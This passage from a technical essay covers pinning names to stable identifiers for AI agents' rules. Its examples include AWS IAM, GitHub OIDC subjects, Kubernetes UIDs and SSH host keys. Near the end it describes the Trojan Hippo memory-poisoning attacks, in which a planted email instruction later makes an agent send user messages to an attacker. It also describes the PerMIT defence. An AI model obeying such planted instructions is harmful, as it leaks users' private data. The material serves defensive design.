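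Binding a rule to an identifier causes an outage when the object is legitimately replaced. Frichette gives the example of a software company whose customers have all trusted one of its roles. If the company deletes and recreates that role, it loses access to every customer's account at once. Each customer then has to restore access by editing its own policy.

An ID with no name beside it is also hard to review. In the comments on AWS re:Post's *Understanding AWS's Handling of Deleted IAM Roles in Policies*, a reader asks how to find out which role an ID belonged to. The reader worries that an attacker could insert the ID of a role from an unknown account and that it would pass for a harmless leftover. An AWS expert replies that logs and configuration history may still hold the ARN if the company had set up the right recording beforehand. A paired record would keep the name with the ID, so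 a reviewer could at least see which role the author had meant.

Customers who prefer a rule that follows the name can use a condition called aws:PrincipalArn:

```
"Condition": { "ArnEquals": {
    "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/Megan" } }
```

AWS stores this ARN as text and compares it with the ARN of whoever makes the request. A recreated Megan therefore regains access immediately, and an impostor who created a role with that name in the same account would gain it just as quickly.

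#### Deny statements after a role is rebuilt

AWS policies can deny access as well as allow it. The AWS page on the Principal element, the part of a policy that lists people and roles, covers both kinds of statement and doesn't distinguish between them when describing the conversion to IDs. It says that once a role is deleted, the policy "no longer applies", even to a new role with the old name. On that description, a statement denying access to Megan would lapse once somebody recreated the role, just as a ban on John's ID would. The page presents the conversion as a protection and doesn't mention this side effect.

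AWS's sample statements for denying access mostly avoid the problem because they use aws:PrincipalArn. For example, AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* shows how to deny every action to a role or user listed by ARN. The ban would still cover a deleted and recreated role, but it would miss a renamed user because renaming changes the ARN.

AWS also recommends the same condition for a different purpose. One sample policy denies access to everybody except a role with a certain ARN. That exception works as a permission. Anyone who recreated the exempt role under its old name would escape the ban, although they would still need permission from another policy to open the files.

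An administrator could cover both cases with two Deny statements, one for the ID and one for the ARN. Tenable's *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* shows a sample request that contains both a role's ID and its ARN, so AWS has both values when it decides. However, AWS would still refuse the request rather than ask about it.

### GitHub puts both values in one string

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for software projects, such as testing code or installing a new version on a company's servers. A job often needs access to the company's cloud account. GitHub gives the job a token, a short-lived signed statement about the job, and the cloud provider checks the signature. The provider then compares one field of the token, the subject, with the text in a rule the company has stored.

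Microsoft's *Migrate GitHub Actions federated credentials to immutable subjects* (2026) gives these examples of the old and new subjects for the same repository:

```
Old:  repo:contoso/payments-api:ref:refs/heads/main
New:  repo:contoso@5544123/payments-api@821093847:ref:refs/heads/main
```

The old subject contained only the names of the owner (contoso), the repository (payments-api) and the branch (main). The new one adds GitHub's numeric IDs for the owner and the repository.

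#### The recycled-name problem

*Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) explains how an attacker could exploit the old format. A company lets the repository corp-payments/payment-service install software in its AWS account. Six months later it ends the project and deletes the repository and the GitHub account that owned it, but leaves the rule in AWS. After a waiting period, GitHub lets anyone register the name corp-payments. An attacker registers it, creates a repository called payment-service and runs a job there. GitHub signs a token with the same subject as before, and AWS gives the attacker the old project's access.

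GitHub signs tokens for all its customers in the same way, so the signature proves only that the job ran in a repository with that name. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the standard behind these tokens requires that a subject never be reassigned, which the old format couldn't guarantee.

Skverer, who works for Astrix Security, checked the GitHub names trusted by cloud rules in the company's data. He found that nobody held 14% of the names in AWS rules and 24% of those in Azure rules. Astrix sells software for finding forgotten access of this kind, so it has an interest in the problem, and other researchers can't easily check the figures without the same data.

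To exploit a free name, an attacker also has to know which cloud identity trusts it. Skverer searched public code on GitHub and verified that about 10,000 jobs logged in to a major cloud provider. Just over 13% of them exposed the identity in plain text. About 60 relevant GitHub names become free each month, so he estimates that attackers could take over around eight cloud identities a month using public information alone. The estimate assumes that owners who abandon their names expose their cloud identities about as often as other owners do.

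#### A hyphen that made two owners look the same

GitHub announced its remedy on 23 April 2026. The first version put a hyphen between each name and its ID, so a subject began "repo:octocat-123456/my-repo-456789". But GitHub also allows hyphens in ordinary names. Boost Security Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes how an attacker could register an organisation whose name joined another account's name and ID with a hyphen, such as "octocat-123456".

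He tested this with two organisations of his own. The "victim" was boguscorp, with the ID 124409894, and used the new format. The "attacker" had the literal name boguscorp-124409894 and used the old one. Their subjects began with the same characters:

```
Victim, new format:    repo:boguscorp-124409894/whatever-1219544299
Attacker, old format:  repo:boguscorp-124409894/whatever-1219544299
```

A cloud provider that compared the strings could not have told the two apart. The recycled-name attack works only on names their owners have given up, but this one could have worked against any active organisation that switched to the new format. At least one other person had noticed this and registered the name aws-2232217 about 19 minutes before the researcher thought of the attack.

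He reported the flaw on 24 April, and GitHub removed the feature about an hour later. He knew of no evidence that anyone had been attacked. GitHub later brought the feature back with the @ sign joining the name to the ID. That sign can't appear in the name of a GitHub user or repository, so no name can now look like a name joined to an ID.

The flaw arose because GitHub joined two values in one string without a reliable separator. Separate fields avoid this. GitHub's tokens already contain the names and IDs of the repository and its owner, each in its own field. PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, checks the owner's numeric ID and ignores the subject, so neither the recycled names nor the hyphens affected it. Microsoft (2026) shows Azure customers how to check the separate ID fields as well as the subject.

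#### What happened on 15 July

GitHub first announced that the new format would become automatic on 18 June 2026, but then postponed it. Its current reference gives the date as 15 July 2026, as do Microsoft and the Ministry of Justice's *GitHub Actions OIDC Immutable Subject Claims*, a guide for British government staff. Since then, new repositories have used the new format automatically. Older ones keep the old format until somebody renames or transfers them, or their owners choose to switch. The change doesn't apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines.

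An attacker who now creates a repository under an abandoned name gets a subject that contains IDs, which won't match an old rule that contains only names. Because the new format also applies to renamed and transferred repositories, the attacker can't get around it by giving the abandoned name to an old repository. An attacker who claimed an abandoned name before 15 July might still have a repository that uses the old format.

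The change also affects honest owners. If a company renames or transfers a repository, its jobs lose access to the cloud until somebody updates the stored rule. Microsoft recommends preparing for a planned switch by adding a rule for the new subject, testing it, and only then deleting the old rule.

The new format doesn't prevent this problem at the next rename. If contoso renames payments-api to billing-api, the repository's ID stays the same but the subject changes, so a rule that requires the exact old string won't match. The string works like a paired record for a permission, except that a mismatch leads to a refusal instead of a question. A rename leaves both IDs unchanged, but a transfer gives the repository a new owner with a different ID, and a recreated repository must get a new ID or the protection wouldn't work. Microsoft's page, whose metadata labels it as AI-generated, confuses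 this by stating that both IDs stay the same in all three cases.

GitLab, a competitor with the same problem, starts a subject with either the project's path, which is a name, or its numeric ID, but never both, according to Microsoft's *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (2026). A rule that uses the ID still works after the project is renamed. GitLab also refuses to issue tokens when a path previously belonged to another project that was deleted or renamed. This protects rules that contain only a name, without any action from their owners.

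### Kubernetes keeps two fields

Kubernetes stores a name and an identifier together for a different reason. It needs to know which objects belong to which others, so that it can clean up after a deletion. For example, a ReplicaSet is an object that keeps a set number of copies of a program running, and each copy runs in an object called a Pod. Every Pod holds a reference to its ReplicaSet. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* shows one, here shortened:

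```
ownerReferences:
- kind: ReplicaSet
  name: my-repset
  uid: d9607e19-f88f-11e6-a518-42010a800195
```

An owner reference in Kubernetes must include both the owner's name and its UID. If an operator deletes the ReplicaSet my-repset and creates another with the same name, the new one's UID won't match the UID in the Pod's owner reference, showing that this isn't the original owner. Kubernetes usually fills in both fields automatically.

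Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains that most owners must be in the same namespace, or subdivision of the system, as the objects that belong to them. If an owner isn't there, Kubernetes treats the reference as absent, and it may delete the dependent object once it has verified that all its owners are missing. This default is sensible for Pods, which a ReplicaSet can easily replace, but it would be dangerous for an agent's prohibition, because one wrong character in the record could lead to the deletion of the object that the rule protects.

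With the UID precondition described in the previous section, a request to delete this ReplicaSet looks like this:

```
DELETE .../replicasets/my-repset

preconditions:
  uid: d9607e19-f88f-11e6-a518-42010a800195
```

Kubernetes' *DeleteOptions* lists a second precondition, resourceVersion, which changes whenever the object does. An agent that includes only the UID asks Kubernetes to delete this ReplicaSet, whatever its current settings. If the agent also includes the resourceVersion, Kubernetes will reject the request when somebody has edited the ReplicaSet since the agent last read it.

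### What makes an identifier fit for a pin

A pin needs a unique identifier, but identifiers on many platforms are unique only within a limited scope, such as one Kubernetes installation or one AWS region. A paired record should therefore include the account and region, or whatever else defines that scope. Otherwise, a check run in the wrong account might look for the correct identifier among that account's objects.

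Each object's identifier should also have only one spelling. Otherwise, the program has to convert all the spellings to one form before comparing them. AWS accepts either a 12-digit number or a longer ARN for the same account, and its storage service accepts a third form. A program that compared these as plain text would report mismatches between identifiers for the same account.

The identifier has to last as long as the object does, and the platform must not give it to another object afterwards. Not every identifier meets both conditions, though people often assume that anything with "ID" in its name does. A username can change, and a telephone company can give an old number to a new customer. Reuse is more dangerous in a permission than in a prohibition. If a number passes to a stranger, a rule that permits sending confidential documents to it lets the agent send them to the stranger,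 while a ban on calling it only blocks harmless calls.

The enforcement layer must be able to read the identifier just before the action. GitHub's tokens and AWS's requests include it. An agent that clicks through a website may see only the name on the screen, even if the site stores an ID in its database. The layer would then need another way to look up the ID, such as the site's API, and would have to verify that the ID and the on-screen name referred to the same object.

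Finally, identifiers differ in how much can be verified. An SSH server proves that it holds its key, but anyone who reads a database's ID has to trust the platform to report it correctly. GitHub's signature on a token proves that GitHub supplied the repository's ID and that nobody altered it on the way, but the cloud provider still has to trust GitHub to have the right repository.

### The same object or the same contents

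An identifier such as db-7f3a stays the same while the database's contents change. A digest is a value that a hash function computes from the contents themselves, so it changes when they do. Digests look much like identifiers, and people use both to pin things, but they detect different changes:

| Event | Object identifier | Digest of the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody renames the object | Same | Same |
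| Somebody edits the object | Same | Different |
| Somebody makes an exact copy | Different | Same |
| Somebody deletes the object and restores the same contents | Usually different | Same |

In GitHub's tokens, the field repository_id identifies the repository a job came from, whatever code it contains that day. The field workflow_sha gives the hash of a commit, which fixes one version of the job's instructions. A company that trusts a team to change its own code can write a rule for the repository. If it wants to approve only the version it has reviewed, it needs a rule for the commit hash and a new rule for every later version.

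An SSH fingerprint is a digest of the server's key, not of the files on the server. An administrator who keeps the key can replace every program on the machine without changing the fingerprint, so in practice the fingerprint identifies the same server over time, whatever software it runs.

The choice for an agent's rule depends on what its author wants to keep constant. A digest suits an approved script but not a live database. A rule against sending a certain document to outsiders could use both a digest and an object identifier. The digest would match an exact copy under another name, though anyone could avoid the match by adding a space to the document.

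### Two sources of truth

Many engineers would object to storing a name and an identifier together, because a record should hold each fact only once. If the two values conflict, a program has to decide which one to use. One part of the program might use the name while another uses the identifier, so that a deletion goes to one database and the log entry describes another. Somebody also has to keep both values up to date. With GitHub's new subjects, for example, a repository's jobs can lose access after a rename even though its ID hasn't changed.

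This is a good argument against using both values to find an object. The enforcement layer should send the platform only the identifier it has checked, as described in the previous section, and should never fall back on the name when the identifier fails. But the layer uses the recorded pair to detect changes. The pair records that this name belonged to this identifier on a certain date, which remains true after a rename. If the platform now returns a different pairing, something has changed since somebody confirmed the rule. The layer couldn't detect this from either value alone.

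AWS customers already get some use out of such a disagreement. CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building systems from text files, can compare those files with the live systems. AWS re:Post describes a case where the file still contains the ARN of a deleted role. The live policy now shows the bare ID, so CloudFormation reports that the policy has changed. This report is a correct warning that a trusted role is gone, though an operator might find it annoying.

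The objection also suggests that nobody should be able to update only the name or only the identifier in a paired record. Whoever confirms a change should replace both in one step, with a new date, so that the record always holds a pair that someone has seen together.

### Contacts, files, folders and web pages

Cloud databases and code repositories have good identifiers because their platforms assign them. Agents also handle everyday objects, for which the best available identifier is often weaker:

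| Object | What people use as its name | Best identifier to store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File or folder in Google Drive | Title | Google's file ID | A copy gets a new ID |
| File or folder on a computer's disk | Path, such as /home/ana/report.txt | The file system's internal number | The system can reuse it |
| Person on a chat service | Display name | Account ID | Somebody else may be using the account |
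| Person in an address book | Name on the entry | Email address or phone number | It can pass to somebody else |
| Web page | Web address | None for the page itself | Its owner and contents can both change |

Files on a local disk are hard to identify reliably. A Linux file system gives each file an inode number, which stays the same when a user renames the file within that file system. But after someone deletes the file, the system can give its number to a new one. Some text editors also save a document by writing a new file and moving it over the old one, which changes the document's number even after a small edit. An agent that stored inode numbers could therefore raise frequent false alarms. For a file that should never change, a path with a digest is a better choice. For a working document, the path alone may be the best practical option, with a backup in case the agent makes a mistake.

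Like the test database in the previous section, a folder keeps its name and ID when its contents change. An agent allowed to empty the folder could therefore delete a thesis that a colleague had moved there.

People have no universal identifier that an agent could check. The unique number of an address-book entry identifies the entry, not the person, so it stays the same if somebody changes the email address. An agent that is allowed to send contracts to a lawyer should therefore store her email address along with her name. Where a mistake would be serious, the lawyer could sign her messages with a private key so that the agent can verify them, though few people outside technical jobs are likely to do this.

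A web address works as a name, because the domain can change hands and its owner can change the page at any time. A valid certificate shows that the server controls the domain today, but not that the same company owned it last year. If an agent is allowed to follow the instructions on a page, the safest arrangement is to save the reviewed text and have the agent use that copy. The agent could instead read the live page and compare its digest with that of the reviewed version, but the digest should cover only the instructions. Otherwise, a changed advertisement or date elsewhere on the page would stop the agent.

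## The first binding: where a wrong object can be recorded

Even the best identifier doesn't help if an agent records the wrong one at the start. Suppose a company allows its agent to pay Acme, a supplier the agent has never dealt with. The first invoice the agent finds under that name comes from a fraudster, so it records Acme with the fraudster's account number. From then on, the fraudster's invoices match the record in both name and account number, and the agent pays them without asking. When Acme's own invoice arrives, only the name matches, so the enforcement layer stops the payment and reports that the account number differs from the one on record. A changed account number is a common sign of invoice fraud, so a careful employee may well reject the real invoice.

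A pin protects whatever object the program recorded first. If that was the wrong object, the check makes the mistake harder to correct, because the right object fails the check and the wrong one passes. Hostile pinning on the web would have exploited the same effect.

### A misspelt host name

A wrong object can be recorded without any attacker. In *Why Key Fingerprints are Important*, Spinellis (2007) describes typing "soruceforge" instead of "sourceforge" while trying to log in to a machine at SourceForge, a site for open-source projects. The SSH client showed him a fingerprint, he answered "yes", and the client permanently stored the key under the misspelt name. He hesitated only when the machine asked for a password, because he normally logged in with a key pair. He admits that he seldom checked fingerprints.

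The misspelt domain was for sale, and its machine could have been collecting passwords. Spinellis thought it more likely that somebody used SSH to administer the machine.

The client had recorded a true binding, since the key did belong to the machine at the misspelt address, but he had wanted a different machine. If he had saved that address in a script, every later login would have matched the record. If he had typed the name correctly the next day, the client would have found no entry for it and shown its usual first-contact prompt. The two keys would never have conflicted, so no warning would have revealed the mistake.

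### The odds with and without a pin

Suppose that each encounter with a name carries the same small probability p of deception, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through n encounters safely is (1 − p)^n, so a program that checks nothing has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of at least one deception. Under trust on first use, only the first encounter is dangerous, provided the user refuses every later mismatch. The risk is then p, however many encounters follow. With p at one in a thousand, the figures are:

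| Encounters | Risk with no check | Risk with trust on first use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |

The low chance of recording a wrong object makes pinning look better than it is, because the error lasts. If each account number has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an agent that checks nothing misdirects one payment in 1,000 on average. An agent that pins the first number will probably misdirect none, but if that number is wrong it misdirects all 1,000, so its average is also one. Pinning helps most where a single mistake does most of the harm, as with a deletion, or where somebody will notice the error early. An attacker whose key is pinned in SSH seldom gets the full benefit, because he has to keep intercepting connections, whereas a fraudster whose account number is on file receives each later payment without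 doing anything more.

The risk also applies once per name. An agent with 50 suppliers has 50 first encounters, so at the same p, the chance that at least one record is wrong is 4.9%.

The assumption of independence often fails. An attacker can choose the moment of first contact, for example by sending a false invoice in the week a company announces a new supplier. If the risk is 5% at the first encounter and 0.1% at each later one, then over 100 encounters the risk is 5% with trust on first use and 14% with no check. Trust on first use is still safer, but by a factor of about three instead of 95. A user can also make the first encounter safer than later ones by connecting from a network she trusts.

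The same error can also affect many encounters. If an agent always looks up account numbers in a tampered list, it will get the same wrong answer every time. The risk with no check is then also p, so pinning does not reduce it.

### Comparing the key over another channel

The SSH remedies all add a second source of information about the key. The oldest is to compare the key's fingerprint with a copy received another way, such as by telephone. In a guide published by Symantec, the writer suggests putting the fingerprint on a secure web page, and recalls an employer that printed its main server's key on a laminated card of emergency phone numbers. Staff kept the card in their wallets, so they could check the key even from an internet café.

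Users without such a copy can log in first and then compare the key file on the server with the key they accepted. This check is weaker because they may already have typed a password, and an attacker relaying the session could alter what they see.

### Fingerprints in the DNS

A domain's owner can also publish fingerprints in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The record type is called SSHFP. APNIC's *Improving SSH’s security with SSHFP DNS records* (2022) gives an example, here shortened:

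```
someserver.tld.  3600  IN  SSHFP  4 2 C6DE2110F23A...
```

The 4 stands for the key algorithm Ed25519, the 2 stands for the hash function SHA-256, and the rest is the fingerprint.

1. The administrator generates the records with OpenSSH's own tool and adds them to the domain's DNS entries.
2. The administrator turns on DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that shows whether anyone has altered a DNS record.
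3. The user switches on the client's VerifyHostKeyDNS option, which is off by default.
4. When the client receives an unknown host key, it fetches the SSHFP records and looks for one with the same algorithm and fingerprint.
5. If it finds a match and the records are authentic, it connects without asking. Otherwise it falls back on asking the user.

APNIC explains that without DNSSEC the records add no security, because an attacker who can replace the server's key can also replace the DNS answer. Even with DNSSEC, many clients rely on a DNS server elsewhere to check signatures and trust its reply. Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, note that this assumes a trustworthy network between the client and the DNS server. On a hotel's wireless network, an attacker may control that connection.

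Neef and Wisiol measured how many domains use these records. They checked a list of popular sites and the names that appeared in public certificate logs over 26 days, then connected to the SSH servers they could reach.

| | Popular sites | Names in certificate logs |
|---|---|---|
| Names checked | 953,147 | 136.5 million |
| Names with SSHFP records | 105 | 17,672 |
| Of these, SSH server reachable | 72 | 11,524 |
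| At least one key matched | 63 | 10,378 |
| Matched and protected by DNSSEC | 28 | 3,896 |

Only about one name in 10,000 had the records. This figure understates their use among SSH servers, because many of the names have no SSH server and a scan from outside can't reach a company's internal machines. About 90% of the reachable names had a record that matched at least one of the server's keys, but fewer than half of those names had DNSSEC. Some of the mismatched records had the right fingerprint but the wrong algorithm number.

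A later study, *Fix it* by Hennig, Neef and Mayer, scanned 26.5 million German domains and found 10,462 with SSHFP records. The researchers could reach SSH servers at 3,267 of these. Half of those (1,638) had an insecure setup, 437 because the fingerprints didn't match and 1,201 because DNSSEC was missing. The researchers wrote to 518 domain owners, and 27% fixed the problem. Some owners didn't control the servers or the records themselves and would have had to go through a hosting company.

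### Asking what others see

*Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University that needs no work from the server's owner. It uses a group of servers, called notaries, at different points on the internet. Each notary regularly connects to SSH servers and secure websites, records the keys it receives, and signs a history of them. When a client receives a key it doesn't know, it requests the histories from several notaries.

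The client then applies two thresholds. A key has a quorum if at least q of the n notaries currently see it, and its quorum duration is how long that has been true without a break. Suppose a client asks eight notaries, requires six to agree, and wants the agreement to have lasted a day:

| Situation | Notaries that see the offered key | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real server, old key | 8 | A year | Accepts |
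| Attacker on the user's hotel network | 0 | – | Refuses |
| Attacker next to the server since this morning | 8 | Three hours | Refuses |
| Attacker next to the server for a week | 8 | A week | Accepts |
| Real server, new key this morning | 8 | Three hours | Refuses |

The attacker in the hotel can't forge the notaries' replies, because they are signed. If he blocks them, no key reaches a quorum and the client refuses to connect. Wendlandt and colleagues thought local attacks like this the most likely, so they advised asking only four to ten notaries. An attacker next to the server deceives every notary at once, and then only the notaries' history of the server's keys helps. Requiring a key to have kept its quorum for longer protects against longer attacks, but also shuts out honest servers that are new or have just changed keys.

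The notaries also learn which servers people connect to. In the version Wendlandt and colleagues built, a notary started watching a server only when a client first asked about it, so the first client to ask got several views of the key but no history. The researchers used the system at their university for nearly a year and found it valuable on public wireless networks, but they didn't measure how many attacks it caught or how many real keys it refused.

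Neither SSHFP nor Perspectives would have caught Spinellis's error, because both test whether a key belongs to the name the user typed. The owner of soruceforge.net could have published a correct, signed fingerprint, and every notary would have recorded the same key for years. A fingerprint from SourceForge, the organisation he meant to reach, would have exposed the error because it didn't depend on his spelling.

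### When the agent has to find the object

Agents are more exposed to Spinellis's kind of mistake than SSH users are. An SSH user types an exact address, and the client only has to find out which key goes with it. A person giving an agent a rule usually supplies just a name or a description, so the agent also has to find the object.

Suppose the rule is "you may send contracts to Dana Ruiz". The address book lists the company's lawyer under that name, but it also has an entry that the mail program created when a stranger wrote in as Dana Ruiz. If a search returns the stranger's entry first, the agent may store that address. Zhao and colleagues found that even the newest models nearly always went ahead when a search returned only one of two matching records.

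Duplicates can cause the same error with no outsider involved. If a user forbids changes to the folder "Taxes 2025" and the agent pins a copy that a colleague made, the agent will protect the copy and remain free to edit the original.

An attacker can also plant an entry in the agent's memory well before the user makes any rule. Trojan Hippo, a set of test attacks on agents' memory, does this with a crafted email containing a hidden instruction, which the agent's memory system stores when the agent reads the email. In a later session, a question about a topic such as the user's health or taxes triggers the instruction, and the agent sends the user's message to the attacker. Undefended agents were just as vulnerable after 100 harmless sessions. An attacker could use the same method to plant a sentence such as "our accountant's address is now…", which the agent would later find when it needed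 an address to pin.

### Confirming an agent's first binding

The simplest precaution is to look up the object when the user makes the rule, because she is still there and knows what she means. Suppose a lawyer forbids the deletion of prod-orders in March, but the agent first looks up the name in June, after an upgrade has moved the name to a replacement database. The agent will pin the replacement and leave the database she cared about unprotected. An early lookup can't cover objects that don't exist yet, such as tonight's backup, and the agent can still choose the wrong object in March.

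For that, the agent can show the user what it found before storing anything. If she asked it to protect "the production database", the screen might show:

```
Which database should I never delete?
  1. prod-orders      db-7f3a   last order: 2 minutes ago
  2. orders-staging   db-19d2   last order: 14 March (test)
  3. Neither of these
```

The last column matters most, because few people would recognise db-7f3a. The program should take these details from the platform, since a description written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. The list should also come from a complete search. A user who sees only one candidate may well accept it without wondering whether there are others.

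A company can avoid many of these questions by importing bindings from a directory that an administrator maintains, such as a list of production databases or approved suppliers. This resembles the known_hosts file that an administrator prepares for everybody on a computer. Somebody still has to make the first binding, but one employee can phone the supplier once on behalf of all the company's agents. However, an error in the directory affects every agent. The SSHFP studies suggest that errors in such lists go unnoticed, and that owners often don't correct them even after being told. The agent must not be able to edit the directory.

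When nobody is available to confirm a binding, the enforcement layer can mark it as provisional. A provisional permission would let the agent prepare a payment but not send it. A provisional prohibition should take effect at once, since blocking the wrong deletion usually does little harm. The layer should also require confirmation before the agent deletes any other object that fits the user's description, because the pinned object may be the wrong one.

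The mark is most useful when a mismatch occurs. If the real Acme's invoice conflicts with the stored account number, the agent should ask the employee about it and say that nobody ever confirmed the stored number. The employee then has no reason to assume the older number is right, and can telephone Acme.

Repeated use alone shouldn't confirm a provisional binding, because fifty payments to the fraudster would all go through without error. In Perspectives, a long history counts as evidence because separate observers saw the same key, and an attacker would have had to deceive them the whole time. An agent that rereads its own record adds no new observations.

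### PerMIT: confirm a value once, then reuse it

Researchers don't appear to have compared these remedies for agents, but *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests one similar to the second. It describes a memory for agents that treats everything as untrusted except what the user typed or explicitly confirmed. Web pages, emails, tool results and even text the user pastes in are untrusted.

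PerMIT divides the work between two language models. A protected agent plans and calls tools but can't read untrusted memory. A second model, which has no tools, searches that memory. When it finds a value, the protected agent receives only a handle, a token that stands for the value without revealing it.

In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a user types "Email Dr. Lee's number to my sister" and includes the sister's address. The agent asks for Dr. Lee's number, gets a handle and puts it in the body of the email. Before the email goes out, PerMIT opens a gate that lists the candidates, marks them as unverified, and shows the exact text that would be sent and its source. One candidate is an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, and the other is 555-0100. If the user accepts the number, PerMIT stores a confirmed copy, and the agent can send it by email again without asking.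 If the agent tries to use the number with a different tool, the gate opens again.

Jiang and colleagues prove that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or accepted for that tool. They used the proof assistant Lean to check the proof for a single user's memory. The proof assumes that the display is accurate and that whoever accepts a value means to accept it.

They tested the system on Trojan Hippo with different deciders at the gate. The table gives the range over four models. Usefulness is the harmonic mean of scores on seven kinds of harmless task, so a very low score on any one kind lowers it sharply.

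| Who decides at the gate | Successful attacks | Harmless requests rejected | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (accepts everything) | 0–10% | None | 86–96% |
| Simulated user who is always right | 0% | 0% | 86–96% |
| The agent's own model | 0% | 9–14% | 79–90% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B, a small model | 0% | 17–26% | 67–80% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model | 0% | 8–32% | 50–80% |

Without PerMIT, attacks on the same four models succeeded up to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the type of memory. The zeros are limited evidence that the deciders work, because even the gate that accepted everything let through at most 10% of attacks, leaving few harmful values to catch. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt their text to fool a particular decider. They didn't measure how much work the gate makes for people, but in harmless tests with three of the models it opened about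 once per test, often enough that a person answering it might soon stop reading the questions.

PerMIT stores each confirmation for a value and a tool but, unlike a paired record, doesn't attach a name. The confirmation also has no limit on purpose or time. If a user accepts Birch's account number for the payment tool, the agent can later use that number to pay an invoice from Acme without asking for confirmation again. PerMIT also treats anything the user types as trusted, so it would have accepted Spinellis's misspelt address.

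A wrong confirmation lasts, as it does in SSH. If the user accepts a false number for Dr. Lee, the agent can keep using it without asking, while the real number will trigger the gate as a new, unverified value. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with TMA-NM, another recent defence for agents' memory, which requires fresh approval for each concrete action. That stops one mistake from authorising the next action, but the user has to answer many more questions.

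PerMIT can also share confirmations among users. In the tests, once ten users or agents had accepted an entry, others could use it without confirming it themselves. Like asking notaries, this depends on the observers being independent. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the risk of approving a false entry rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. Ten people who read the same convincing fake web page may all accept the same wrong phone number. Sharing also suits public facts, such as a company's address, better than a rule about prod-orders, because people outside the company can't know which database its lawyer meant.

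## Legitimate changes: renames, replacements and new keys

Even a correct first binding goes out of date. Administrators replace keys, restore databases from backups and give returning staff new accounts. Each change gives a familiar name a new identifier, which is also what happens when an impostor takes the name. The draft standard *Host key update mechanism for SSH* (Miller, 2026) calls an uncoordinated key change "effectively indistinguishable" from an attacker taking over the connection. Descriptions of legitimate changes can also sound like attacks. For example, AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides the Ability to Rename Database Instances* (2013) says that new databases can "assume the identity" of an existing one.

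The values differ in both cases, so comparing them more carefully doesn't help. The program needs evidence of succession, meaning confirmation from the old object, or from someone with authority over it, that the new object takes its place. Rotation is the engineering term for legitimately replacing a key or other identifier while the thing it stands for continues.

### A server that announces its next key

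For most of SSH's history, a server had no way to tell its clients about a new host key. When an administrator changed the key, every laptop that had stored the old one refused to connect. In *SSH host key rotation*, Proulx (2024) quotes Nico Kadel-Garcia, who gave servers rebuilt with fresh keys as one reason so many people disable known_hosts entirely, in a post to a mailing list for OpenSSH developers.

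OpenSSH has had a remedy, the UpdateHostKeys setting, since 2015, and its developers turned it on by default in 2020. It works like this:

1. The client checks the server's current key against known_hosts, and the user logs in.
2. The server sends a list of all its public host keys, including any that the administrator wants to use later.
3. The client picks out the keys it hasn't seen before and asks the server to prove that it holds the matching private keys.
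4. The server signs a message with each of those private keys. The message contains the new public key and a value unique to this session, so nobody can reuse the signature elsewhere.
5. The client checks the signatures and stores the new keys under the server's name. It also removes stored keys that are no longer on the list.

To rotate a key, the administrator adds the new one, keeps using the old one for a few weeks, and then removes it. Anyone who has connected in the meantime sees no warning.

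The first version lacked the proof in steps 3 and 4. Miller's *Hostkey rotation, redux* (2015) credits Philipp Kern and Jann Horn with finding the resulting flaw. A commenter on Miller's earlier post gave the example of a script that copies a settings file from a minor web server, edits it, and copies it back. An attacker who controls the web server alters the file and announces the public key of the company's central login server as one of his own. When the script reconnects to return the file, he passes the connection on to the login server. The login server's key matches one the client has stored for the web server, so the script installs the attacker's settings on the wrong machine. The attacker can't do this if he has to sign with the login server's private key.

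The proof made rotation less flexible. Miller's *Key rotation in OpenSSH 6.8+* (2015) had advised administrators to announce reserve keys while keeping the private halves offline, so that clients would already have a replacement key on record in an emergency. This no longer works, because a server can't sign with a key that is offline. UpdateHostKeys is therefore mainly useful for planned changes, and even then a user who doesn't connect during the transition will get the warning.

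A new key can't be more trustworthy than the old key used to announce it. If a laptop stored an attacker's key on a hotel network, the attacker can use that key to announce more. Christoph Anton Mitterer raised two related objections on the developers' mailing list. A server might use a weak old key to introduce a strong new one, and an attacker who briefly controlled a server could distribute keys that administrators might overlook during cleanup. Miller (2020), in *UpdateHostkeys now enabled by default*, replied that introducing a new key this way was no worse than continuing to use the weak one, and that people had to remove stored keys after a break-in anyway. The second reply seems less complete, since users have to hear about the break-in before they can remove the keys. Step 5 helps a little, because a client drops the attacker's keys the next time it reaches the repaired server.

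According to the manual published by Arch Linux, the client also accepts new keys only if it found the server's old key in the user's own known_hosts file. It ignores announcements from servers it recognised through the system-wide file that an administrator maintains.

### Moving the pin to a signing authority

With UpdateHostKeys, the old key has to be available and trustworthy when the new one arrives. A host certificate removes this requirement. The company creates one signing key, and its administrators put the public half on every laptop in a line such as:

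```
@cert-authority *.example.net ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3...
```

This makes the client trust the signing key for any machine whose name ends in example.net. The administrators then use the private half of that key to sign a certificate for each server. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026) lists the certificate's contents, including the server's public key, the host names it is valid for, and start and end dates. The client checks the signature, the dates and that the certificate lists the name it is connecting to. The server must also prove that it holds its own private key.

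If a fire destroys cvs.example.net, an administrator can build a new machine, generate a new key and sign a certificate for it. Users see no warning because their laptops have pinned the signing key, which rarely changes, rather than the machine's own key.

This makes the signing key far more valuable than any host key. Anyone who steals it, or persuades an administrator to sign the wrong certificate, can impersonate every server the laptops trust that key for. Miller therefore recommends precautions such as keeping the key in separate hardware or offline, and having clients trust it only for certain domains. His draft doesn't define a way to revoke a certificate, so each program needs its own list of certificates to refuse.

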